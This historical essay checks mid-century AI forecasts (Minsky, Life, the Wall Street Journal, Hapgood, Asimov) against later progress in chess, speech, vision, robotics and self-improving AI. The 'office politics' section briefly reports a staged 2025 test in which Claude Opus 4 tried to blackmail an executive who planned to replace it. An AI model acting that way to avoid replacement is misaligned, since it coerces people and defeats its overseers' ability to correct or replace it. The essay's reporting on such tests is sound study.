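The denials are probably true at least in part, because Raphael and Minsky complained independently about the same article and the SRI papers support Raphael's account. But most readers know the denials only from books that appeared between nine and 27 years later, and no recording of the interview is known. Minsky could have said something similar as a joke, or with conditions that Darrach dropped. The forecast is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though it is good evidence of what Life told its readers. Darrach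 did not say who made the remark about 15 years, so nobody could deny making it. It was bolder than the view of most respondents to a 1972 survey of researchers, who expected to wait more than 20 years.

### Chess and David Levy's bet

The first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. Darrach accordingly presented game programs as forerunners of Shakey's reasoning. He wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players. That was generous, since two contenders for the world championship had won all eight of their games against Arthur Samuel's program in 1966. His chess example was Mac Hack, an MIT program that had begun playing in human tournaments in 1967 and could beat some good amateurs. He wrote that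 it would probably "master the masters" in four or five years.

Some researchers had bet on a similar forecast. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert and others joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes reached £1,250. Darrach's deadline passed in 1975, when the best programs were still no better than strong amateurs. In the summer of 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in Toronto to decide the bet. He won 3½ to 1½, losing one game.

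Programs then improved steadily. One had already beaten a grandmaster, Michael Stean, in 1977, but only at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought, which beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a regular tournament game in 1988 and beat Levy 4–0 the next year. Some of its builders moved to IBM, where they developed Deep Blue. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

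Much of the improvement came from speed. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking n turns ahead requires examining about 35ⁿ positions. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is enough for six turns (35⁶ is about 1.8 billion) but not for seven (35⁷ is about 64 billion). Programs looked much further by skipping positions that could not affect their choice of move. If a move allows the opponent to win the queen, for example, the program need not examine the opponent's other replies. At best, this reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root, so three minutes are enough for about 13 turns.

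If "master the masters" means playing as well as a master, the forecast came true in 1983, eight years late. Most readers would have taken it to mean beating the best players, which makes the forecast 22 years late. Deep Blue did not obviously bring a human-level machine any closer, since it could only play chess.

### The five tasks in 1978 and 2026

The Minsky quotation is unusually easy to test because it names five tasks. The standard is the ability of an average person, so a machine need not read Shakespeare as well as a scholar or tell jokes as well as a comedian.

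**Reading Shakespeare.** By 1978 scholars had used a computer to index every word in the plays, but no program could explain what happens in one. The most advanced reading programs worked on news stories. One of them, FRUMP at Yale University, identified the type of story and searched for a few facts expected in that type. According to a well-known anecdote, it summarized a story saying that the Pope's death had shaken the world as a report of an earthquake. Large language models can now explain a speech line by line, compare characters and answer questions about their motives. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit, though later models are much stronger. An average adult would probably have done no better than GPT-4, so 2023 is a reasonable date for when computers could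 read Shakespeare, 45 years later than forecast.

**Telling a joke.** A computer of 1978 could print a joke that somebody had typed in. In the mid-1990s, a program called JAPE made up its own riddles from a dictionary of meanings and sounds, such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." ChatGPT could write jokes on any subject in 2022, 44 years after the forecast's 1978 deadline. In 2024, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California had people rate jokes by ChatGPT and by ordinary people, and the raters found ChatGPT's at least as funny.

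**Playing office politics** requires a machine to work out what several people want, make alliances and sometimes conceal its intentions. No machine in 1978 came close. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and often betray one another, and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. In 2025 Anthropic tested language models in a fictional company, where they read in the company's emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office. Both cases were staged, and by a strict reading of the scoring rule they don't count as arrival, but they show that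 the skill clearly exists.

**Having a fight.** If this means a quarrel, a program could manage a limited one before the deadline. In 1972 the Stanford psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby, whose work Darrach described, wrote PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. It kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and gave hostile replies when a user provoked it, but it could quarrel only about its delusions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could argue about more subjects. In February 2023 it insisted to a user that the year was 2022 and told him that he had not been a good user. A fistfight is harder for a machine. Humanoid robots boxed in a televised tournament in Hangzhou in May 2025, but people controlled them from the ringside.

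To grease a car in 1970, a mechanic raised it, found the small fittings on the steering and suspension joints, wiped each one clean, pushed a grease gun onto it and pumped. A robot would have to do this on different models, in poor light, among dirty and worn parts. The industrial robots of 1978 repeated stored movements and could not have found the fittings. Robots still have great difficulty with work like this. Figure, an American company, reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, but they were repeating one task with parts in known places. Earlier that year, Physical Intelligence, also American, showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that they had not seen in training, though they made frequent mistakes. As far as is publicly known, no robot in late 2026 can grease an ordinary car it has never seen without help. Most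 modern cars have sealed joints, so few people now need a robot that can.

The forecast was for one machine that could do all five tasks, so it is at least 48 years late. The unnamed colleagues' 15-year forecast is at least 41 years late. Machines became able to do most of the language-only tasks within a few years of each other in the early 2020s, but they still can't do the manual one. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that the skills people find easiest are often the hardest to build into machines.

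### Machines that improve machines

According to the second half of the quotation, a machine that reached average intelligence would teach itself and become a genius within months. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described in 1959 how a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion". In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

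Darrach's article includes a more worrying version of the same idea. Researchers at MIT told him that a computer able to program computers would soon be followed by one able to design a computer more intelligent than itself, and so on. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Minsky thought it would be hard to switch off a system that ran a country's economy or defence, and that a machine able to write its own programs might override any ethical rules people had given it.

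Machines first taught themselves at great speed by playing a single kind of game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played against itself on thousands of specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had been improving for years. This is close to the self-education that Life described, except that AlphaZero had no general intelligence to begin with. It improved so fast partly because every game gave a clear result within seconds, whereas feedback on greasing a car or doing research is slower and less certain.

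Language models came closer to the general version. They learn mostly from human writing, but they now also help to build their successors. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a way to speed up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 percent. This reduced total training time by only 1 percent, because the calculation had taken up about 5 percent of it. To speed up AI research as a whole, machines have to improve most of the work.

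As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Lederberg gave no deadline for his forecast that computers would write programs in any field, but it has largely come true about half a century later.

The climb to genius level has taken longer than the few months predicted in Life, even in the subjects where machines are strongest. About four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. The machines did not make that progress alone, since companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, and thousands of researchers ran the experiments. Machines also began helping to design better machines before any of them could do everything an average person can, the reverse of the order in the quotation.

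## The Wall Street Journal, 1973: machines that see, hear, speak and sing

In June 1973, two and a half years after Life's article on Shakey, the Wall Street Journal ran a story headed "Latest Machines See, Hear, Speak and Sing—And May Outthink Man". Only the headline is readily available, because Fred Hapgood quoted it in *Computers aren't so smart, after all* (1974), a sceptical essay in The Atlantic. The reporter, the machines and the experts are unknown. Hapgood may have misquoted the headline slightly, since he made small mistakes elsewhere, such as calling the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus "Herbert".

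A reader can still test the headline by itself. Its first four verbs are in the present tense, so they are claims about 1973, and each lag is counted from that year. "May outthink man" is a forecast, but nobody can score it because it is hedged and has no date or task. It is nearly the same as the subtitle of Life's 1961 feature.

### Hearing in 1973

Speech recognisers of the 1960s had very small vocabularies. Science News' *Speech recognition has come a long way in 50 years* describes a promising 1967 device that recognised only the words "one" to "nine". Running speech is much harder to recognise than single words because speakers don't pause between words, and short words turn up inside longer ones, as the sound of "four" does in "California".

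In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year programme on connected speech. According to Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a group of scientists that included Allen Newell set the target. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar and subject. It should respond within a few times the sentence's duration on a computer that performed 100 million instructions a second. It should also make semantic errors, which means misunderstanding the request, in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Mishearing "a" as "the" usually doesn't count as a semantic error.

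When the Wall Street Journal's story appeared, Carnegie Mellon had been demonstrating its first attempt, Hearsay-I, for a year. In tests on a range of subjects, the program got 45 percent of words and 69 percent of sentences wrong, although the sentences averaged fewer than four words. With spoken chess moves, a task for which the researchers had trained it carefully, it got only 7 percent of words and 21 percent of sentences wrong. It could use the position on the board to reject interpretations that made no sense as moves. A reporter who saw only the chess demonstration would have thought that the program recognized speech fairly well, and could not easily have told how much it relied on knowledge of chess.

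### How Harpy met ARPA's target

Carnegie Mellon's next system, Dragon, put all the allowed sentences into one network and checked every path through it. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes a program that kept the network but followed only the best few paths at a time.

Before anyone spoke, Lowerre's program compiled the grammar, the vocabulary and the possible pronunciations into a network of speech sounds. Each complete path through the network was one way of saying an allowed sentence. Harpy then divided a recording into short segments, compared each segment with stored examples of the speaker's sounds, and looked for the path that matched best overall.

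Harpy could not try every path. On average, about 33 words could come next at any point in a sentence, which allows roughly 1.3 billion six-word sentences (33⁶). So after each segment, Harpy kept only the best path and those close to it. Programmers now call this beam search.

Suppose a user asks, "Who wrote about speech?" The program adds points to a path for each mismatch with the recording and drops any path whose total is more than 5 points above the lowest. This invented example uses whole words for simplicity.

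| Words heard | Paths and mismatch points | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One | "How" 3, "Who" 4, "Show" 12 | "Show" |
| Two | "Who wrote" 6, "How many" 14 | "How many" |

After one word, the correct path, "who", is in second place. A program that kept only the top-ranked path would have chosen "how" and later had to go back. Harpy would still have both paths when the second word arrived. That word sounds like "wrote", which the grammar in this example allows after "who" but not after "how".

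Researchers first demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words for requesting documents, got 3 percent of words wrong and made semantic errors in 5 percent of sentences. It used about 28 million instructions per second of speech, a tenth of what the target allowed. The PDP-10 computer at Carnegie Mellon still took about a minute to process each second of speech.

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Its forecasters had some advantages over Life's and Fortune's, because they chose a goal they thought money and effort could reach, defined it in numbers, and got the money.

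They also chose a very restricted setting. Harpy's main test used five speakers, who had first read about twenty sentences each so that the program could learn their voices. On spoken digits, its word error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when it used the same stored sounds for everyone, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. If a user said something outside the grammar, Harpy could at best return the wrong sentence. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes Harpy's sister system. It had a more flexible design that combined guesses from independent modules, but it misunderstood 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one.

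### From factory commands to conversation

The first commercial recognisers did much less than Harpy. According to The Economist's *Computers learn to talk* (1979), Threshold Technology of New Jersey had sold more than 500, mostly for sorting and quality control. An inspector whose hands were full could say "pass" or "fail", or name an article's destination. Some experts thought a real two-way conversation with a computer was 20 years away. An engineer at Dialogue Systems thought machines could already understand continuous speech if processing power were cheaper.

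A few years later, Time's *Developing machines that will both speak and listen* put the price of a speech recogniser at about $2,000 for fewer than 100 words and more than $10,000 for 800. Most worked for only one person and could fail if that person had a head cold. IBM hoped to demonstrate automatic dictation in a laboratory in about five years. It did so by the mid-1980s with a system that eventually recognised 20,000 words, although the speaker had to pause after each one.

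IBM's researchers had replaced the fixed list of allowed sentences with probabilities. They used the formula that IBM later applied to translation, with a recording in place of the Russian sentence. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but the first is far more common, so the program chooses it unless the recording matches the second clearly better. A speaker can say almost anything, because the program treats an unusual sentence as unlikely rather than impossible.

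James Baker, who wrote Dragon at Carnegie Mellon, used a similar approach in a commercial product. In 1997 the company he had founded with Janet Baker released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate to an ordinary personal computer without pausing between words. It was useful but made many mistakes. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud. In December 2000 The Atlantic wrote that dictation software almost lived up to its promise.

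Neural networks removed much of the difference in the 2010s. In 2017 Microsoft's recogniser got 5.1 percent of words wrong on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. IBM had measured the same rate for professional transcribers who could listen more than once. In mid-2025 the leading program on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognisers, averaged 5.6 percent across eight English tests. It got 1.6 percent of words wrong on clear readings from books, but about 10 percent on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt one another and sit far from the microphone. Harpy's error rate was as low as 3 percent only because its users could choose from so few sentences.

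Conversation took longer than dictation because a machine also has to produce a sensible reply. ChatGPT gained a voice in September 2023, so the experts in The Economist were about 24 years too early. The engineer was probably wrong that only the cost of processing held back continuous speech. Dictation also needed better statistical methods and large collections of recordings and text.

### Speaking and singing

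In 1961, twelve years before the Wall Street Journal's story, John Kelly and Carol Lochbaum programmed an IBM computer at Bell Laboratories to sing "Daisy Bell", and Max Mathews programmed the accompaniment.

Kelly and Lochbaum treated the throat and mouth as a row of short tubes of different widths. When a sound wave passes from a tube with cross-section A₁ into one with cross-section A₂, part of it bounces back. The reflected share of the pressure is

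r = (A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ + A₂)

If the tube narrows from 3 square centimetres to 1, r is 2/4, so half the pressure wave reflects. The reflections strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and this pattern makes "ah" sound different from "ee". The program fed a buzz into the first tube, or a hiss for sounds such as "s", and calculated what came out of the last one. Changing the widths changed the speech sound, and changing the pitch of the buzz produced a tune.

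The output was a list of numbers that a loudspeaker could play. The Harvard Crimson (1968) explained that a computer sending out 20,000 three-digit numbers a second could in principle make any sound. That was correct, but a three-minute song takes 3.6 million numbers, and the hard part is choosing them.

By 1973 a Bell Laboratories group could turn ordinary typed English into speech. Their program used a pronouncing dictionary and rules for rhythm and pitch, and the voice was understandable but clearly mechanical. "Speak" and "sing" therefore accurately described laboratory machines, although singing was not new.

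Talking machines soon became commercial products. In 1976 Raymond Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people. Two years later Texas Instruments used a single chip to produce speech in Speak & Spell, a toy that taught children to spell more than 200 words. Products like Speak & Spell played back words from a small stored vocabulary, and in 1979 The Economist wrote that a machine with an unlimited vocabulary might be "only a few months away". This is a rare case of a reporter predicting something that already existed, since Kurzweil's machine could pronounce words that nobody had recorded for it.

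Making the voice sound human took much longer. In 2016 DeepMind's WaveNet used a neural network to generate each number in a digital recording based on the numbers before it, with 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. The next year, listeners scored a Google system called Tacotron 2 at 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, while recordings of a professional speaker scored 4.58. In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues, listeners judged artificial copies of particular people's voices to be human 58 percent of the time, and real recordings only 62 percent of the time.

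From 2004, musicians could enter words and a melody into Yamaha's Vocaloid software, which sang them. In 2024, Suno and Udio generated complete songs without the user having to supply words or a melody.

### Seeing edges and blocks

A computer receives a picture as a grid of brightness values. Early vision programs looked for edges, places where the brightness changes sharply. In a row of six points with the values 12, 11, 12, 58, 60 and 59, the differences between neighbours are −1, 1, 46, 2 and −1. If the program counts any change of more than 20 as an edge, it finds one between the third and fourth points. Repeating this along every row and column produces dots that the program can join into lines.

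A shadow or a spot of dirt also changes the brightness, so the program finds edges that aren't there. And when two sides of a block are equally bright, it misses the edge between them.

Other programs worked out what the lines meant, usually in scenes of plain blocks. In 1971, David Huffman and Max Clowes independently published the main idea, which was to label each line in a drawing of blocks as an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds in, or the outline of a block in front of something else. An outline can have its block on either side, so each line has four possible labels.

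Where two lines meet, there are 16 (4²) combinations of labels. Three lines can meet in three basic shapes, each with 64 (4³) combinations, so there are 208 in total. But if exactly three faces meet at every corner of every block, only 18 of these combinations can occur. A line must also have the same label at both ends. If the corner at one end allows only "sticks out" or "folds in", and the corner at the other allows only "sticks out" or "outline", the line must stick out. This then rules out combinations at the neighbouring corners. In 1972 David Waltz of MIT extended the method to drawings with shadows and cracks, and his program often eliminated all but one interpretation.

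This was elegant, but it needed a nearly perfect line drawing, which edge finders seldom produced from a real photograph. Hapgood explained that researchers had split seeing into a low-level job of finding lines and a high-level job of interpreting them, so false information from the first made the second useless. Newer programs tentatively identified an object early and then searched for the features it should have. They were more practical, but somebody had to specify what to expect in each setting.

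Probably the best seeing machine of 1973 was Freddy, a robot at the University of Edinburgh with two television cameras and a mechanical hand. Patricia Ambler describes in SIGART Newsletter (1973), a bulletin for AI researchers, how someone could tip a box of toy parts onto Freddy's table and leave. About an hour and a half later, Freddy would have picked out the parts it needed, laid them in order and assembled a toy car.

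Freddy could do this because the parts appeared to its camera as white shapes on a black table, and it identified them by their outlines and holes. A person first spent two or three hours teaching it to recognise and handle the parts, then another two or three hours teaching it the assembly. Freddy treated anything it did not recognise as a heap. It tried to pull an object out and, if that failed, swept its hand through the pile. It could recover if it dropped a part during sorting. The assembly took about half an hour, and Freddy did it by touch alone and could not recover if something unexpected happened.

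A Science article in the same issue reports that a Stanford machine with a hand and camera could assemble a simple pump from parts lying at random on a table. So a few machines could "see", but only objects that people had taught them to recognize, and only against a suitable background.

Computers could not make sense of ordinary scenes until there were neural networks that learned what to look for. In a 2012 contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. A network from the University of Toronto was wrong 15 percent of the time, and its best rival 26 percent. Microsoft cut the error rate to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a person who had practised for the test. That year Google Photos began letting people search their own pictures for things such as dogs or beaches.

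Machine vision has remained uneven. In September 2025, ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, reported that people read 89 percent of the clock faces correctly, while the best of eleven AI models read 13 percent correctly. Later models may well have done better, but the score was surprisingly low for systems that could describe almost any photograph.

The table measures each verb twice, once for a useful product and once for roughly human performance on a standard test.

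| Ability | Useful product | Lag from 1973 | Near-human test result | Lag from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Photo search, 2015 | 42 years | Naming objects, 2015 | 42 years |
| Hear | Continuous dictation, 1997 | 24 years | Telephone conversations, 2017 | 44 years |
| Speak | Reading machine, 1976 | 3 years | Reading sentences aloud, 2017 | 44 years |
| Sing | Vocaloid, 2004 | 31 years | No standard test | None |

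The date when such products arrived depends on how much a machine must do to count as hearing or seeing. Systems that recognised single spoken words were on sale for factory use in the 1970s, and simple industrial cameras were inspecting parts by the 1980s. But most newspaper readers would have taken "hear" and "see" to mean more than that.

### Hapgood's reply

Hapgood had himself played about five games against Mac Hack, the MIT chess program that Life had praised, and nearly lost the first. Then he noticed that it was good at quick exchanges but poor in slow positions, so he kept the positions slow, and beating it soon became boring. In the last two games, the program did not reply when he was about to checkmate it. A programmer found it going over the same variations repeatedly and suspected a bug.

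He complained that people who wrote stories like the Wall Street Journal's were determined to believe. They never seemed to notice how artificial the settings were or how much researchers had simplified the problems. They also didn't ask why machines had taken over so few assembly line jobs, which were an obvious target. Freddy's black table and Hearsay-I's chessboard were good examples of these artificial settings and simplified problems.

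Hapgood's best evidence was the address reader, a machine that had to work outside a laboratory. The Postal Service badly wanted one, but after ten years of well-funded work, the most advanced model could handle only 5 percent of the mail. It recognised 90 printed typefaces and 15 from typewriters, but could not read handwriting and failed on unusual sizes or faint print. Each machine cost $800,000 and the minimum order was 35, or $28 million. Amtrak's ticket reader, which had to recognise only two typefaces, cost about $45,000.

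The comparison shows how quickly variety raises the cost. It can also be used to measure later progress, because the task has hardly changed. By 2013 the Postal Service's machines could read about 98 percent of hand-addressed letters, and clerks handled the rest by looking at pictures of the envelopes.

The criticism of reporters may be unfair to this story, because Hapgood quoted only the headline. The reporter may have described the machines' limits in the text below it, as John Kobler did in the Saturday Evening Post in 1950. IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, also ran such a headline in July 1974, "Intelligent machines are on the way". Stephen Coles, an AI researcher at Stanford Research Institute, was one of the article's four authors, though its summary raised the question of whether such machines were "just around the corner" or "blue sky".

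Hapgood also argued that the public and AI researchers meant different things by "intelligence". To most people, an intelligent being has purposes of its own and something like free will. The researchers thought intelligence was a large collection of abilities with no inner mystery behind them, and that a machine with enough of the right abilities would be intelligent in every sense. When a program proved a theorem, researchers saw one more human ability that a machine could reproduce, while the public saw a mind that had found a new way to express itself and naturally wondered what it would do next.

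Hapgood considered whether the researchers could have avoided the confusion by calling their work something like "advanced automation research". He thought this would probably not have worked, and that giving up the word "intelligence" would have meant conceding that science could not explain intelligence.

Hapgood's distinction between the researchers' sense of intelligence and the everyday one explains the fear that computers would seize power better than it explains the failed forecasts. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts, one of which Hapgood quoted, were about abilities, which is what researchers meant by intelligence, and they were still far too early. Simon and Newell had also insisted to Richard Bellman that they meant "think" in its everyday sense, so the two senses were not always as separate as Hapgood suggested.

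### How Hapgood's own forecasts did

Hapgood recommended "extreme care" in predicting what computers would mean for society. He made several predictions himself, including that it was "at least possible" that programs able to react reasonably to fairly complicated situations would gradually come into use during the 1980s.

Hapgood's forecast came true on time, within narrow limits, partly because it was modestly worded. From 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON, which applied thousands of written rules to work out which components each customer's computer needed. It saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies built many more of these "expert systems", with mixed results. *Mind Games*, an article in Processed World, quotes a Silicon Valley programmer who thought most existing AI programs didn't work. It also cites Fortune's admission that people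 had made the initial discovery of a molybdenum deposit, supposedly the greatest success of a program called PROSPECTOR.

He also reported that some at MIT hoped an "electronic repairman" would assemble, inspect, maintain and repair electronic equipment within five years. Machines now assemble and inspect huge numbers of circuit boards. But in late 2026, at least 47 years after those five years ended, no publicly known machine can do the general repair work of a human technician.

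Hapgood expected the new programs to spread extremely slowly, because each would be expensive and somebody would have to tailor it to one setting. This was a good description of AI for more than forty years. It stopped being true when language models made one program useful for thousands of purposes, and ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within a year of its release. Hapgood also expected the public to be indifferent to new achievements, which was wrong at least in the case of ChatGPT.

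Hapgood's warning about surveillance proved more accurate. If machines learned to recognise speech and faces, he wrote, governments could monitor hundreds of thousands of telephone calls at once and automatically compile records of people's routines. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency had for years been converting calls into searchable text. Several governments, most extensively China's, now use cameras that recognise faces. Hapgood gave no deadline, so the lag can't be calculated.

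He ended by predicting that people would come to value the emotional side of human nature more, because they stop admiring an ability once a machine has it, as they did with planning freight routes. Madrigal, in *Computers Aren't So Smart, After All*, a later note recommending the essay, added that emotional understanding was still beyond AI. That has become harder to defend. In 2023 John Ayers of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions without knowing who wrote them. They rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, and 5 percent of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies on an internet forum, so the comparison favors ChatGPT. The raters also judged only how the answers read, and people who think empathy requires feeling something would not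 accept that as a test.

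## Cautious reports and forecasts from the same years

Other writers had told the public before Fred Hapgood did that machines were less clever than the headlines implied. In the 1960s, the New York Times, Harper's and Scientific American published sober accounts of the same research, and Life printed one too. Most of these accounts described what machines could not yet do. Isaac Asimov also gave a date, so readers can check his forecasts the same way they check the bold ones.

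### Asimov's forecasts for 2014

Asimov, a biochemist and science fiction writer, visited the New York World's Fair of 1964 and imagined what such a fair would show fifty years later. Asimov (1964), in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, an essay for the New York Times, began with "I don't know, but I can guess" and went on to make dozens of forecasts. These are the main ones about machines and their effects:

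| Forecast for 2014 | What existed in 2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots exist but are "neither common nor very good" | About 1.5 million factory robots and more than 10 million simple robot vacuum cleaners | Right |
| Miniature computers serve as robots' brains | Nearly all robots used them | Right |
| A clumsy robot housemaid is on show | Laboratory robots that folded towels and fetched drinks | Right, as an exhibit |
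| Gardening robots have appeared | Robot lawnmowers, on sale since the 1990s | Right |
| Much effort goes into vehicles that drive themselves | Google's test cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles | Right |
| Telephones show the caller, documents and books | Smartphones | Right |
| Kitchen units cook a breakfast ordered the night before | Coffee makers with timers | Wrong |
| Fairgoers ride in small driverless cars that hover | Driverless pods at Heathrow Airport, on wheels and their own track | Wrong |
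| Machines do nearly all routine jobs better than any person | People still cleaned hotel rooms and picked goods off warehouse shelves | Wrong |
| All high-school students learn binary arithmetic and programming | Most American schools taught no programming | Wrong |
| People mostly tend machines, and boredom is a widespread disease | Most people had ordinary jobs | Wrong |

Six of the forecasts were right and five were wrong, though some of these results are debatable. For example, the world had about two billion households, so fewer than one in a hundred could have owned one of the ten million vacuum cleaners, although ten million may sound like enough to call them common.

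Asimov thought IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid at a 2014 world's fair in New York, a large, slow machine that picked up debris and sorted it into "throw away" and "set aside". New York held no world's fair that year, so the forecast is best judged by whether anyone could have exhibited such a robot. A staged demonstration does not normally show that an ability has arrived, but it would be enough here because Asimov forecast only an exhibit. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had not seen before, taking about 25 minutes over each. Researchers had to program such tasks one at a time, so "general" housework, as Asimov put it, was still out of reach.

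His record outside computing was also mixed. He correctly expected large solar power stations in the desert and only unmanned landings on Mars. He wrongly expected colonies on the moon, underground suburban houses, cordless appliances with radioactive batteries, and nuclear fission supplying well over half of humanity's power. In 2014 fission supplied about 11 percent of the world's electricity. Scientific American (2014) concluded that technology had been relatively easy to foresee and human nature had not. This overstates the success of his technological forecasts, which also included the radioactive batteries and hovering cars.

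The essay's famous line about robots also conflicts with its failed forecast about jobs. Tidying a house is a routine job, and a clumsy robot that does it slowly is not doing it better than any person. Asimov may have expected factory and office machines that didn't look like robots to take over most routine work, but that only partly resolves the conflict. People usually quote only the line about robots.

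### Why the robot forecast did better

A fifty-year horizon would have removed most, but not all, of the error in the shorter forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala, two researchers who collected 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive, found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. If Fortune's experts had been given fifty years instead, Marvin Minsky's deadline for a conversing computer would have moved from 1974 to 2014, making it 8 years too early rather than 48. Herbert Simon's chess forecast would have come true ten years before its deadline, but his forecast of an important theorem would still have been 19 years too early.

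Asimov's concrete claims made his forecasts easier to check but not more accurate, and a detailed forecast can be wrong in more ways. Driverless rides for the public did arrive in 2020, but without the jets of compressed air he predicted.

His forecast probably succeeded mainly because he claimed so little about robots. He predicted only that they would exist, and an industrial robot had been in use since 1961. The forecasts that failed were mostly the sweeping ones, about all students or nearly all routine jobs.

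He was not especially sceptical about the machines of 1964, and two years before the ALPAC report he took IBM's exhibit at the fair, where a computer translated Russian into English, as evidence of how "smart" machines already were. His record also does not show that outsiders forecast as well as specialists. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the two groups' forecasts were indistinguishable, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

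### The robot laboratories in 1967

Three years before Life visited Shakey's laboratory, Maguire and Arnold (1967) reported on the same project and its counterparts at MIT and Stanford University for Electronics, a trade magazine for engineers. *Intelligent robots*, subtitled "slow learners", called the machines "laboratory curiosities".

At MIT, Minsky had a camera, a computer and an arm with a two-finger grip. He told the reporters that the machine could so far only stack identical blocks. The next goal was to build a toy house with an arched roof, which would require the program to work out whether a given block fitted a given spot. Minsky conceded that the robot was "minimal in many respects", and he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its associations with science fiction.

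Stanford Research Institute had not yet finished its vehicle. Charles Rosen hoped it would one day fetch a waste basket from one numbered room and deliver it to another, finding the rooms and the basket on its own. He joked that it could replace the mail boy, "but it would be expensive". He could not say when it would be able to do the waste basket task. "Nobody really knows today how to make a computer representation of the real world," he said, and describing every object separately would use too much memory.

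John McCarthy, at Stanford University, was more optimistic about memory and believed 64,000 words would be enough to program abstractions, though he would not elaborate. But he did not think faster computers would solve the main difficulty, which was getting machines to do these things at all.

Three years later, Life made far more ambitious forecasts of a robot alone on the moon and a human-level machine within eight years. The laboratories had made progress in between, but not nearly enough to justify the difference.

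### A program that could read "RAT" but not "Rat"

General readers could find the same kind of caution in Lucy Eisenberg's "What Computers Can't Do", which Harper's published in August 1965. Harper's Magazine's *A Jangling Noise of Words* (2024) reprints part of it. Eisenberg's main example was Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's letter-reading program at MIT, which could identify the letters in "RAT" but failed on "Rat".

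Selfridge had described the design at the 1958 conference on mechanised thought. Small routines called demons each detect one feature, such as a slanting stroke. Each letter also has its own demon, which adds up points for the features that count towards that letter, and the program chooses the letter with the highest total. Suppose the demon for A gives two points for each slanting stroke and one for a crossbar. A capital A then scores five. A lower-case "a", with a round bowl and an upright stem, scores nothing, and a demon that counts uprights and curves, such as the one for D, will probably win. Somebody could add features for the lower-case letter, but italics and handwriting would cause the same problem.

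Eisenberg noted that children learn to recognise patterns while still in the crib, whereas computers were "exasperatingly rigid" and failed on questions almost identical to ones they could answer. She wrote that no existing computer could hold the varied conversation Alan Turing had imagined or read "your aunt Agatha's inimitable scrawl", and both statements remained true for decades.

Even so, she wrote that it was hard to name an intellectual skill computers could not perform, although she had just named one. She probably meant that for almost any skill, some program could do a little of it. People often overrated computers this way, and her article did too, though it was one of the more careful ones of the decade.

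### Minsky on programs that improve themselves

Minsky wrote about AI in *Information*, Scientific American's September 1966 special issue on computers. He counted about 30 experiments at the level of his examples, and wrote that each program worked "only in a narrow problem area". Nobody could make a versatile program by combining existing ones, because they represented objects and ideas too differently to communicate.

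One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems in English. It could handle this one: Mary is 24, which is double the age Ann had reached when Mary was as old as Ann is today. STUDENT rewrote the problem as simple sentences, with x for the number of years since then, and turned them into equations. If A is Ann's age now,

24 = 2(A − x)

24 − x = A

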